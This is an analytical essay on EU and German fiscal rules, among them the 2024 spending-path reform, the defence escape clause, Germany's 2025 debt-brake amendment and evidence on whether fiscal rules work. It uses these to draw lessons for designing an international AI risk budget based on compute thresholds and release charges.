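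Net expenditure excludes interest, one-off items, the part of unemployment benefits due to the business cycle, EU-funded spending, and the national share of EU-funded programmes. It also adjusts for new tax measures. If a government with net spending of 500 has a 3% ceiling on net spending growth, it may spend 515 the next year. It may spend 525 if it raises taxes by 10, but only 505 if it cuts them by 10. The tax adjustment corrects the main flaw in a simple expenditure rule, which ignores tax cuts.

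### The control account and smaller fines

The Commission records deviations from the path in a *control account*, like the one in Germany's debt brake. The thresholds are 0.3% of GDP in a single year and 0.6% in total, so a government that overshoots by 0.25% every year stays below the annual threshold but crosses the cumulative one in the third year. Unlike in the Swiss compensation account, a debit does not automatically lower later ceilings.

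Crossing a threshold can lead to an excessive deficit procedure only if the country's debt is above 60% of GDP and its budget is not close to balance. The Commission expects Lithuania's total deviation to reach 3.7% of GDP in 2027, about six times the threshold, according to *Iš Europos Komisijos*, from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt. Lithuania's government expects debt of 48.2% of GDP, so the deviation alone cannot lead to a procedure, though a deficit above 3% of GDP still could.

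A companion law also made fines smaller and repeatable. A euro country that ignores a formal notice to cut its deficit faces a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until it acts. At the full rate, the fines would take two years to reach 0.2% of GDP, the standard fine that the EU cancelled for Spain and Portugal in 2016. A smaller fine should be easier to impose, but no government has yet reached that stage under the new rules.

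### Rules or standards

The reform is a compromise between a common numerical rule and a judgement about each country. Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer (2021), in *Redesigning EU fiscal rules*, had wanted to go further and abandon numerical rules. They argued that debt sustainability depends on too many things, including interest rates and growth, for simple rules to capture, and that no rule could be complex enough to anticipate most situations.

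They proposed *standards* instead, which are general requirements that someone has to interpret in each case. In the columnist Andreas Kluth's example, "Don't drive faster than 55 mph" is a rule and "Don't drive at excessive speed" is a standard. A standard can allow for fog or an empty road, but drivers and police may disagree about what it requires.

Under the proposal, national fiscal councils or the Commission would use simulations to assess each country's debt, and an independent body such as the European Court of Justice would preferably settle disputes. This would require a change to the EU treaty, according to Economic Policy's *Fiscal standards for Europe*, a summary of the research. IPS Journal's *Breathing in new life into the European fiscal monster* accepts the focus on sustainable debt but argues that technical bodies should advise and the Commission, as a politically responsible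 institution, should decide.

Another objection is that country-by-country assessments weaken equal treatment. If two countries have the same debt but different paths, the difference may reflect their economies or how well their governments bargained, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. Large countries have the most bargaining power. Germany's government raised the concern about equal treatment during the reform negotiations and pressed for the common safeguards. The safeguards make treatment more equal but bring back some of the rigidity that Blanchard and colleagues wanted to remove, since a country with debt of 91% of GDP must cut it twice as fast as one with 89%.

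### An exemption for defence, then energy

The first large test came within a year, when the Commission invited all member states in March 2025 to use the regulation's *national escape clause* for defence. The clause allows the Council to let a country deviate from its spending path when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its budget, provided the deviation does not endanger the sustainability of its debt. From 2025 to 2028, a participating country may exceed its path by the increase in its defence spending since 2021, up to 1.5% of GDP a year.

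This clause is better designed than the general clause of 2020, because it has a cap, a stated purpose and an end date. But it stretches the idea of an emergency, because governments can plan a four-year rearmament programme and eventually pay for it with taxes, even though Russia's invasion was outside their control. The spending is also likely to outlast the clause. The Commission expects EU defence spending to rise from 1.9% of GDP in 2026 to 2.2% in 2028, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*, so the exemption would end when the need for it was greatest. Daily Baltic's *Kubilius warns Lithuania over planned deficit breaches* (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, has warned that Lithuania's position will become more difficult when the clause ends.

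The exempt category soon widened. In June 2026 the Commission offered limited flexibility for investment that reduces dependence on fossil fuels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. By November its budget assessments referred to the national escape clause "for defence and energy security". The extension has some logic because energy dependence can be a security problem, but the same reasoning could cover food, medicines or computer chips. Nineteen of the 27 member states now use the clause.

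The exemption also lets a country keep to its spending path while adding to the debt that the path is supposed to control. A country that borrowed the full 1.5% of GDP every year from 2025 to 2028 would add 6% of GDP to its debt, before interest and growth.

### The decisions of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Commission published its assessment of the 2027 budgets. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) sets out the results. Eight of 17 euro-area draft budgets complied with the rules, down from 12 of 17 a year earlier (European Commission, 2025). Across the EU, 11 countries risked exceeding their paths. The Commission saw a risk of "material" non-compliance in seven of them (Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain) and put the other four (Czechia, Finland, Germany and Romania) in a milder category.

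France and Italy both complied with their spending paths but are still under excessive deficit procedures. A country can follow its path for years before its deficit falls below 3% of GDP. The Commission also forecast that debt would keep growing as a share of GDP in both the EU and the euro area, so compliance does not yet mean that debt is falling.

The Commission took no further step against eight of the ten countries under an excessive deficit procedure. It asked ministers to find that the other two, Bulgaria and Hungary, had taken no effective action. Ministers had stopped the cases against France and Germany at this same stage in 2003.

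In July ministers told Bulgaria to limit the growth of its net spending to 4.2% in 2026, but by November the Commission expected 10.7%. Even after the defence allowance, the deviation was 2.3% of GDP, according to *Брюксел* on the Bulgarian site ШУМ.БГ. Bulgaria's debt was only about 33% of GDP, so the case was about its deficit and spending growth rather than its debt.

In June the European Commission judged that Hungary was taking effective action, according to the Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience*. By November it saw a significant risk that Hungary would miss its requirements for the year, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). If ministers agree, the Commission can propose new paths for both countries and the suspension of some EU funds. The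 EU cannot fine Hungary for its deficit because Hungary does not use the euro.

The Commission decided that a deficit procedure against Germany was not justified at this stage, although it acknowledged that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion. It forecast a German deficit of 4.1% of GDP, or 3.3% after the defence allowance, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit*. The Commission also acknowledged that defence spending did not explain the whole excess, but it considered the unexplained part small and the forecast for 2026 very uncertain. Lithuania also avoided a procedure, but in its case the Commission found that higher defence spending fully explained the excess.

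An EU official gave several reasons for waiting. German governments often borrow less than planned because investment takes longer than expected. Higher energy prices could also raise tax revenue. A country in the procedure finds it harder to leave, because the defence allowance does not help it do so. The official denied any link to negotiations over the next EU budget.

These reasons are plausible, but this was the second delay in six months. In June the Commission had listed Germany among five countries above or heading above 3%, supported a procedure only for Bulgaria, and said it might look at the others again in the autumn, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*. In November it acted against Bulgaria and Hungary even though the 2026 figures were uncertain. Bulgaria's far larger overshoot justifies much of the difference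 in treatment. Still, if a country can avoid a procedure with a deficit of 3.3% after an exemption, the 3% limit depends on the Commission's judgement, and critics of country-by-country treatment will compare Germany's case with smaller countries' cases. The Commission will have actual figures for 2026 in the spring, so a third delay would be much harder to defend.

### Observable limits for AI developers

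An AI risk budget has the same basic problem as a debt target, because developers control the probability of a catastrophe only indirectly, through what they train and release. Regulators could follow the EU's method and translate the budget into things outsiders can check, such as how much calculation goes into training a model (its *compute*), who can use the model and which safeguards protect it. The EU's AI Act already uses compute in this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

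An independent examiner would estimate how much risk each kind of release adds and publish a schedule of charges before developers started training. The table is an invented example for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The charges count against an annual allowance of 0.020 percentage points.

| Who can use the model | Examiner has verified the safeguards | Safeguards not verified |
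|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| The public, on the developer's servers | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Anyone, by downloading it | 0.030 | 0.030 |

A developer could make three public releases with verified safeguards, or one without them. It could not release a downloadable model at all, and safeguards would not reduce that model's charge against the risk budget because users could remove them. The developer would know this before training, which would weaken any later request for an exception. Disputes would be easier to settle because they would concern facts such as compute and access.

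### How the proxies drift

A schedule like this would start going out of date as soon as the examiner published it. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold fixed for four years, the length of an EU plan, would by the end admit models as capable as those that had needed 16 times as much compute at the start. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, neither of which changes its training compute.

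The other measures would drift too. One customer may run thousands of copies of a model, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much work the model does. Safeguards that pass a test in January may fail in June, once attackers have shared their methods. Charges can also become too high, for instance if defenders fix the weaknesses that a model could once exploit.

Developers would speed up the drift by looking for releases whose risk was understated in the schedule. They could train a model just below the compute threshold, or teach a small model to imitate a large one and gain much of its ability with less compute. The total risk could then exceed the budget even if every developer followed the rules and stayed within its allowance.

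Regulators could instead estimate each model's risk directly, but they would then have to argue over the estimate at every release, just when the developer most wanted a low figure. Using both methods and counting the higher figure against the budget would be safer. The EU similarly kept its 3% deficit limit alongside the spending paths.

The examiner should also update the schedule when it revises its methods each year, and check past releases against the total. Suppose the original charges for the first four years came to 0.40 percentage points, but the examiner now puts the true figure at 0.52. A ten-year budget of 1% would then have 0.48 points left for the remaining six years, and each of five developers would get 0.016 a year instead of 0.020. Developers would rightly object that they had followed the published schedule, and they should not be fined, but the extra risk would still have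 used up part of the budget.

Exempt releases need the same treatment. A government might let a developer exceed its allowance to build a model for national defence, as the EU let member states exceed their spending limits for defence, but the model would still add risk. Regulators should therefore set limits on what they can observe and regularly recalculate those limits from the total risk, including the risk from anything they have exempted.

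## Germany, 2025 and 2026: amending a constitutional debt brake

Since 2009, Germany's constitutional debt brake had limited the federal structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from this limit. Unlike the EU's defence exemption, Germany's has no cap or end date. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment 17 days after the parties behind it announced their plan, when voters had already elected a new parliament.

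Amending the German constitution takes two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments.

### The last weeks of a two-thirds majority

The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) promised in their election programme to keep the debt brake. Two days after the election of 23 February 2025, their leader, Friedrich Merz, ruled out a reform in the near future, according to *Merz und die Schuldenbremse*, a critical commentary from November 2026. Merz has since said he changed his mind because the public row between Presidents Trump and Zelensky on 28 February convinced him that Europe had to do far more for its own defence. On 4 March it became known that the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who were negotiating a coalition, wanted the outgoing Bundestag to loosen the brake.

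The CDU/CSU and SPD hurried to pass the amendment in the old Bundestag because they would lack the votes in the new one, even with the Greens. The new Bundestag would have 630 members, so an amendment would need a two-thirds majority of 420. The three parties would have 413 seats, according to an order of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). The far-right AfD and the Left Party would have 216 between them, enough to block any amendment. In the old Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and SPD held 403 seats and needed 489 votes, and the Greens could supply the rest.

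A new Bundestag must meet within 30 days of an election, and the old one keeps its full powers until the new one meets. The new Bundestag was due to meet on 25 March. On 6 March the CDU/CSU and SPD requested sessions of the old Bundestag for 13 and 18 March.

Members of four opposition parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the vote, according to the law firm Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025). Some argued that the old Bundestag should not reconvene because the new one could meet as soon as the final election result was out. The judges answered that only the new Bundestag decides when it meets, and its future members had not agreed on an earlier date. The Bundestag's president also has to convene the old parliament if a third of its members request it.

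Other applicants complained that they had too little time to study the bill. On 17 March the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to halt the Bundestag vote and left that complaint for the main proceedings. Three days later it also refused to halt the Bundesrat vote. According to the law firm Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025), the judges considered preventive review of laws fundamentally alien to the constitution. The amendment could therefore take effect before any court had decided whether parliament had rushed it unlawfully.

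The Greens at first opposed the plan and reminded Merz of his election promise, as DW (2025) reported. They then used their votes to extend the exemption to civil defence, intelligence services, cybersecurity and aid to countries under unlawful attack. They also secured €100 billion of a planned infrastructure fund for climate programmes and a condition that the fund's investments be additional. They failed to get a higher threshold for the defence exemption, which would have kept more military spending in the ordinary budget.

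Members received the changes on a Saturday, and committees dealt with them the next day. Johannes Vogel of the Free Democrats (FDP) complained that the bill's supporters had given contradictory answers about what it would do. Johannes Fechner of the SPD replied that the bill was twelve pages long and that its subjects had long been under discussion.

The Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 to 206 on 18 March, according to its official record, *Stenografischer Bericht, 214. Sitzung* (2025). The president had first announced 513 to 207. The amendment then needed 46 votes in the Bundesrat, where states governed only by the three parties had 41. Bavaria also voted in favour, as did Bremen and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, where the Left Party shares power, and the amendment passed on 21 March with 53 votes.

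### What parliament changed

Spending on defence and the related purposes now counts towards the debt brake only up to 1% of GDP. If Germany spends 3.5% of GDP on them, it can borrow the other 2.5% without using any of its normal limit. The exemption covers existing spending as well as new spending, so a government that was already spending 1.5% could exempt 0.5% at once and use the room this created in the ordinary budget for something else. In August 2025 the Bundesbank contrasted this with the EU's exemption, which covers a narrower set of expenses and usually exempts only increases in them.

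The constitution now also authorises the federal government to borrow up to €500 billion through a special fund for infrastructure and for making Germany climate-neutral by 2045. The government has twelve years to commit the money. Of the total, €100 billion goes to the states and €100 billion to the Climate and Transformation Fund, which lost €60 billion in the 2023 court ruling.

The 2009 rule had banned the states from running structural deficits, but they may now run deficits of up to 0.35% of GDP between them. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)* (2025) also cancels any existing state law that sets a stricter limit.

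### Was the investment additional?

A fund for additional investment has the same weakness as the old golden rules, because a government can move projects into it that it would have paid for anyway. Parliament tried to prevent this in the amendment, which counts investment as additional in any year when the ordinary federal budget contains an "appropriate" share of investment. A resolution passed with the amendment set that share at more than 10%, excluding financial transactions.

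This test allows the government to shift a good deal of existing investment into the fund. Suppose the ordinary budget is 500 and the government invests 60 of it, or 12%. It can move 9 of that investment into the fund and spend the freed 9 on pensions. The ordinary budget still has an investment share of 10.2%, so the government passes the test without increasing total investment.

The Bundesbank concluded in August 2025 that the government planned to use a significant part of the new borrowing room for other purposes, including filling existing gaps in the budget. It thought Germany could manage higher deficits for a few years, but expected the deficit to reach about 4% of GDP in 2027.

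According to *Merz und die Schuldenbremse*, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, later compared federal investment in the first half of 2026 with its level before the fund existed. It found that more than half of the fund's borrowing was not matched by higher investment, mainly because the government was investing less from its ordinary budget. With invented numbers, if the fund borrowed 20 and total investment rose from 30 to 39, then 11 of the 20, or 55%, would not have increased investment.

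The fund achieved more than ifo's figure suggests if tight budgets would otherwise have forced the government to cut investment, and less if investment would have grown anyway. Half a year is also a short period for railways and bridges, which take years to plan. Planning delays explain why a government borrows and builds slowly, but they don't explain why it invests less from its ordinary budget.

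The government can pass the constitutional test and still fail ifo's, because the 10% share applies only to the ordinary budget. The Bundesbank's proposal for a new debt brake would avoid this by measuring additional investment against a fixed figure from 2024. The Greens' parliamentary group, which had negotiated the constitutional condition, published a legal opinion by Tappe on whether the group could challenge the 2025 budget laws for failing to meet that condition.

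### The commission of 2026

The resolution of March 2025 also called for an expert commission to modernise the debt brake, with legislation expected by the end of that year. But the commission's 15 members held what was probably their last meeting on 8 July 2026, the day n-tv published *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large majority agreed that a limit on the structural deficit was a suitable tool, and that defence spending should return to the ordinary budget and count towards the limit in the medium term. The newspaper reported that no other proposal came close to the two-thirds support the commission required.

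| Supporters | Defence | Borrowing limit |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU members and allies | Returns in steps from 2029 to 2035 | 0.35% of GDP each for the federal government and the states while debt is above 60% of GDP |
| SPD members and allies | Returns by 2040 | The same 0.7% in total, plus 0.8% for investment |
| Economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber | – | Spending path under EU rules, with no stricter national limit |

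Sigl-Glöckner and Weber opposed special treatment for investment because they did not want the constitution to restrict elected politicians' choices. They also wanted full employment to become a constitutional goal of equal rank. The SPD side wanted the extra 0.8% partly to prevent a sudden drop in investment when the infrastructure fund runs out.

The CDU/CSU plan shows how hard an exemption is to withdraw. It would reduce the amount the federal government can borrow by more than €100 billion a year, about a quarter of its tax revenue. The coalition parties were as divided as their experts, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026). Even if they agreed, they would have only 328 of the 420 votes needed, and would need the support of either the AfD or both the Greens and the Left Party.

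Borrowing has continued under the amended rules. The Bundestag's 2027 budget provides for about €210 billion of new debt, including the special funds for infrastructure and the armed forces. The government's plans show interest costs rising from about €30 billion in 2026 to €81 billion in 2030, partly because interest rates are higher.

### A proper repair or a borrowed majority

Supporters of the amendment can point out that parliament followed the prescribed procedure. German public investment had been among the lowest in the EU, and the threat from Russia was real. Fechner argued that the new Bundestag would need months before it could act. He also noted that the amendment only permitted borrowing, so the new parliament would still have to approve each budget.

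Opponents reply that the parties used a majority they had just lost. According to the Bundestag record of the first reading, one opponent accused them of forcing on the new Bundestag something it would never adopt. Future parliaments can decline to borrow more, but they must pay interest on the borrowing that the outgoing Bundestag allowed, and they need the votes of two-thirds of their members to restore the old limit.

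The three parties still held 413 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, only seven short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, so the charge that a defeated majority imposed its will is overstated. The argument about urgency is strongest for defence and much weaker for infrastructure, since Germany's bridges had been in poor condition for years. The Left Party's support for the package in two states suggests that the new Bundestag might have passed a separate infrastructure fund, though possibly after long negotiations.

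It is harder to justify making the defence exemption permanent. Parliament could have met the urgent need with an exemption that ended in 2030 or shrank each year. Only 16 months later, most of the commission's members wanted to bring defence back under the limit, which would require a second constitutional amendment.

### Changing an AI risk budget

A supermajority requirement would protect an AI risk budget only until someone gathered the votes to change it. Suppose twelve governments adopt the illustrative budget and require eight votes for any amendment. Three are home to leading AI developers and want to exempt models built for national defence. They need five more votes, so they offer to exempt medical models too and to give the other governments cheap access to both kinds of model. The exemption that passes is wider than the one they first proposed, as Germany's was after the talks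 with the Greens.

Removing the exemption then also takes the votes of eight governments, so any five can keep it. If the exemption has an expiry date, those eight votes are needed to extend it instead, and any five governments can let it lapse.

| | Votes needed to keep the exemption | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | 5 | 8 |
| Exemption that expires unless two-thirds renew it | 8 | 5 |

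Governments often renew temporary measures, as the EU did with its general escape clause, so expiry dates are not a complete answer. An approaching expiry date also creates pressure. If developers had built half their business on exempt models, ending the exemption all at once could be as painful as finding €100 billion a year in the German budget. An exemption that shrinks by a fifth each year would give developers time to adjust and let governments see early whether they were preparing for its end.

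If governments had to approve any loosening of an AI risk budget twice, at least a year apart, they could not rush it through with a majority that was about to disappear. Under such a rule, the parties that amended Germany's debt brake would have had to win a second vote in the new Bundestag, where they were seven votes short. An independent examiner could use the year between votes to publish an estimate of the risk that the change would add.

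AI changes quickly, so a useful model might miss its market during the year-long wait. Emergencies should go through the escape clause, which is faster but temporary. Developers might also start training models that would be legal only under the looser limit, then argue at the second vote that it would be wasteful not to release them. Regulators should therefore apply the existing limit to training until the second vote has passed.

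Governments could instead let a looser limit take effect only after the next election, so that the politicians who approve it cannot count on benefiting. The United States applies this idea to the pay of members of Congress. But a rule that German amendments wait until the next Bundestag meets would have delayed the 18 March amendment by only a week. Requiring the newly elected parliament to confirm the change would have been a much stronger safeguard. A fixed delay would be simpler for twelve governments that hold elections at different times. It would also suit a limit that a company sets for itself, because a company may keep the same chief executive for a decade.

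The main objection to all these protections is that they also preserve mistakes. If the original limit is too strict, governments that can't make small corrections may wait for a rare chance to make a very large correction. Germany's experience fits this pattern. Its parliament kept a tight borrowing limit for years, then created a €500 billion fund and an uncapped exemption in a single vote. A scheduled review every two or three years would give governments a chance to propose modest changes.

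Tightening the limit should be easier than loosening it, because a government can restore an allowance it cut by mistake but cannot reverse a catastrophe. A simple majority could be enough to tighten the limit, with some notice so developers can adapt. Loosening it should take two supermajority votes at least a year apart, and every exemption should expire unless governments renew it by the same supermajority.

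## What four decades of data show about whether fiscal rules work

Germany amended its debt brake for reasons particular to Germany, and no single case can show whether fiscal rules usually reduce borrowing. Economists have therefore compared many governments over several decades. They agree that governments often exceed their limits, but disagree about how much more those governments would have borrowed without the limits.

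### How often governments exceed their limits

Alonso and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2024, countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. Not every excess broke the law, because some governments had suspended their rules and others had limits that had not yet taken effect. But compliance was weak even before the pandemic. Between 2009 and 2019, about 60% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging and developing ones did not comply with their debt rules. For deficit rules, the shares were about 20% and 40%.

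The excesses tend to last. A country above its deficit limit carries about 58% of its excess into the next year, measured against its own long-run average. A typical excess of 1.9% of GDP therefore takes four or five years to fade. For debt, the share carried over is 87%, so about a quarter of an excess remains after ten years.

Two-thirds of the countries in the sample have changed their fiscal rules since the pandemic, and nearly half of the sample loosened their targets. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to reduce their debt to 60% of GDP. Costa Rica excluded some items from its limits. The West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended its rules in April 2020 and has not formally reinstated them. Some revisions tightened the rules, as when Chile and Colombia added limits on debt.

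About 40% of countries with fiscal rules have correction mechanisms, but the share is only 30% among emerging economies and 10% among low-income countries.

The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, kept by the secretariat of the advisory European Fiscal Board, is a more detailed record for the EU. It compares each country's figures with four limits, on the deficit, debt, the structural balance and spending growth, and ignores the exceptions that EU law allows. From 1998 to 2021, countries met these limits in slightly more than half of cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland met them at least two-thirds of the time, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France did so a third of the time or less.

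High compliance did not mean budgets were safe. In 2007, the year before the financial crisis hit Europe, more than 80% of EU countries met the deficit and debt limits because the boom had improved their budgets. Far fewer met the structural limit, and only a few kept spending growth in line with their economies' underlying growth.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A government can break a rule and still borrow less because of it. If it would have run a deficit of 6% of GDP but runs one of 4% under a 3% limit, the rule has reduced borrowing by 2% of GDP. A government can also comply with a limit that is too loose to affect its budget. Reuter's *National numerical fiscal rules* (2015) therefore examined both compliance and changes in the distance between budgets and their limits, using 23 rules in 11 EU countries.

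Comparing countries with and without fiscal rules doesn't show whether the rules work, because prudent countries are more likely to adopt them. Suppose voters in one country dislike debt, and its government runs deficits of 1% of GDP. It adopts a rule and the deficits stay at 1%. A neighbour with more relaxed voters has no rule and runs deficits of 4%. The two countries' deficits differ by 3% of GDP, but the rule caused none of that difference.

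Comparing a country before and after it adopts a rule can also mislead, because governments often adopt rules after a crisis. According to a policy note from SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, many American states began to require balanced budgets after a financial crisis in the 1830s. Congress had refused to bail the states out, and many had defaulted. If a state's deficits then fell, the cause could have been the new rule, the economic recovery or the knowledge that Congress would not rescue it.

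To isolate the effect of a fiscal rule, economists need to study governments that gained or lost one for reasons unrelated to their own finances. The Swiss synthetic control study was an attempt to construct such a comparison for one country.

### Italian towns with 5,000 people

Italy's central government unintentionally created a much better comparison. In 1999 it limited how fast every municipality's deficit could grow, not counting debt payments and transfers from the central government. From 2001 it exempted municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. In *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016) used this exemption to measure the effects of loosening a fiscal rule.

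Towns just above and just below 5,000 people should be similar, except that mayors' monthly pay rises from €2,169 to €2,789 at that threshold, and higher pay attracts better-educated candidates. To remove the effect of pay, Grembi and colleagues compared the gap in deficits between the two groups before 2001 with the gap afterwards. If, to use invented numbers, towns just below the threshold had deficits €5 per person higher before the exemption and €25 higher after it, the exemption added €20 per person. This method works only if the effect of pay did not change in 2001. Deficits on the two sides of the threshold moved in parallel before then, which supports that assumption.

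The study covered 1,050 municipalities from 1999 to 2004. The exemption increased deficits by about €20 per person, or 2% of the total budget. Spending did not clearly change, but exempt towns cut taxes. Their property tax rates were about 14% lower and their income tax surcharges about 30% lower. Deficits rose only where the mayor could run for re-election, and rose more where more parties sat on the town council. Both results fit the political explanations of deficit bias, though they don't prove any one of them.

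The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is about €17.50 per person for towns within 600 inhabitants of the threshold, and about €9.50 for those within 1,500.

Italian towns were also easier to discipline than a national government. The central government collected their accounts in a standard form and could punish a town by cutting its transfers by 5% and banning it from hiring. The study also measured the effect of lifting a rule, and imposing one could have a larger or smaller effect.

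### Constitutions and neighbours

For national governments, Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann (2018), in *Balanced budget rules and fiscal outcomes*, used data on constitutions going back to the nineteenth century to compare fiscal changes in countries that had added a balanced-budget requirement to their constitutions with those in countries that had not. They estimated that the requirement reduced debt by about 11% of GDP, mostly through lower spending.

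In their 2016 working paper, Asatryan and colleagues also found that a constitutional balanced-budget requirement made a sovereign debt crisis less likely, even after accounting for how much the country owed. They defined such a crisis mainly as a government's failure to make a debt payment on time. When they applied the same method to requirements in ordinary law, they found no evidence of an effect.

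These provisions commit a government to a balanced budget without setting a numerical limit, so they are not fiscal rules in the strict sense. Only 36 countries in the sample had ever had one. Countries that adopt such a requirement may also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. The 2016 paper tried to correct for this by using the difficulty of amending each constitution to predict whether it would contain the requirement, but conceded that a rigid constitution might also affect budgets in other ways.

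*Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (Caselli and Reynaud, 2019) uses neighbouring countries' reforms to separate the effect of a fiscal rule from a country's own prudence. A government is more likely to adopt a rule if its neighbours have done so, because of imitation or peer pressure. The method assumes that the neighbours' reforms affect the country's budget only by encouraging it to adopt a rule. Among 142 countries studied from 1985 to 2015, those with rules had lower deficits, but the relationship disappeared with this method.

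Their assumption is open to challenge because neighbouring countries also share recessions and trade with one another, and both affect budgets directly. Failing to find an average effect also does not prove there is none. Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, note that Caselli and Reynaud did find some evidence that strong, well-designed rules improve budget balances.

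Economists summarise the same evidence differently. Asatryan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, which statistically combines the results of many studies, as showing that rules do constrain governments. Eichengreen and Gupta group it with Caselli and Reynaud's work as finding no significant effect overall but some effect for well-designed rules. Both descriptions could be fair if the effect shrinks in studies that do more to correct for how prudent countries already were.

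The main studies conflict less than they appear to. The Italian towns answered to a higher government that could punish them, and a constitutional requirement is usually harder to repeal than an ordinary law. The average national rule may have neither advantage. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some rules reduce borrowing, but much weaker evidence that just any rule will.

### Borrowing costs and creative accounting

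Lenders seem to value a rule more if it specifies the correction in advance. In Costa Rica, Czechia and Slovakia, for example, the government must adjust its budget when debt passes set thresholds. Alonso and colleagues report a synthetic control study by Acalin and others (2025) of countries that adopted such rules. The extra interest these governments paid, relative to a benchmark, was about 10% lower after six months and more than 25% lower after a year. The one-year reduction averaged 0.75 percentage points, which would save a government €750 million a year on €100 billion of new borrowing.

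This result covers the rule and the correction mechanism together, so it does not show how much the mechanism contributed. It also measures what lenders expected, and they can be wrong. A government may still cancel the correction when it falls due, as the United States Congress has done repeatedly.

Governments can also aim for the most a limit allows. After 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from its structural and spending limits. In the following years, the average overshoot among countries that missed those limits moved towards 0.5%, which suggests that governments treated the tolerance as extra room to borrow.

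*Creative accounting* makes a budget look better without improving the government's finances. One common warning sign is debt that grows faster than the reported deficits can explain. Britain's private finance contracts and the delayed American payments of the 1980s show that national governments do this, but not how often. *To what extent do fiscal spending rules affect budget composition* describes research by Balduzzi and Grembi (2011), who looked for signs of creative accounting in the leftover budget items of Italian towns and found no increase linked to the 1999 rule. Grembi and colleagues also found real changes in tax rates, which a town cannot produce by relabelling its spending. But these towns had to report to the central government in a standard format, whereas a national government has more control over how it presents its accounts.

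### Which design features have support

Some studies examine individual features of rules. *Fiscal Rules and Public Spending* (Gregori, 2014) uses later changes to the Italian municipal rules to compare different kinds of spending cap. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, by Larch, Jankovics and Busse, examines the Fiscal Compact, a 2012 agreement in which 22 EU countries committed to adopting automatic corrections at national level. The table lists correlations separately from estimates designed to identify a cause.

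| Feature | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced-budget requirement in the constitution | Lower debt and fewer debt crises | Causal estimate, for requirements without a numerical limit |
| Correction specified in advance | Lower borrowing costs | Causal estimate, for the rule and correction together |
| Separate caps on types of spending | More binding than one cap on the total | Causal estimate, for Italian towns |
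| Better-designed correction mechanism | Better compliance with EU rules | Correlation |
| Fiscal council that existed before 2011 | Compliance with EU rules 20 percentage points higher | Correlation |
| Higher score on the IMF's index of rule strength | Smaller excess deficits in advanced economies | Correlation |

The correlations may reflect the quality of government more than the design of the rule. Larch and colleagues found that countries with more efficient governments also complied better, and such governments are probably better at both writing a correction mechanism and controlling their budgets. The IMF's index had no statistically significant relationship with excess deficits in emerging and developing economies.

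A fiscal rule's flexibility affects what governments cut. Ardanaz and others (2020), cited by Eichengreen and Gupta, found that governments with rigid rules cut public investment when they reduced their deficits. Governments did not do so if their rules adjusted for the business cycle, had a clear escape clause or exempted investment. Exempting investment may therefore protect it better than the German experience suggests.

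### Average effects and rare disasters

A fiscal rule succeeds if it lowers the average deficit, because debt builds up gradually. A government that borrows 1% of GDP less in 18 years out of 20 will end up with much less debt even if it ignores the rule in the other two, but an AI risk budget could fail if it is ignored for a single year.

Suppose that, without a limit, each of the five developers in the illustrative budget would add 0.030 percentage points of risk a year, for a total of 1.50 points over ten years. With a limit, they keep to 0.020 points in 49 of the 50 annual accounts, but in the other, a developer releases a model that adds 0.60 points. The compliance rate is 98% and the typical developer has cut its annual risk by a third, but the total is 1.58 points, more than it would have been without the limit.

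Regulators could not rely on statistics to determine whether a limit prevented such releases. Grembi and colleagues had more than a thousand towns to compare, but there are only a few leading AI developers. If a limit halved the chance of a very large breach from 4% to 2% per developer per year, the expected number among five developers over a decade would fall from two to one, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

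The finding on debt crises is the closest fiscal research comes to this problem, because those crises are severe and fairly rare. It gives some reason to think that a constitutional limit can prevent disasters as well as reduce averages. In the EU data, countries that comply more often also tend to overshoot by less, so everyday discipline may help prevent large breaches too. But a debt crisis usually follows years of visible borrowing, and a country can recover from one. A dangerous AI release might come with much less warning and may leave no chance to correct the mistake.

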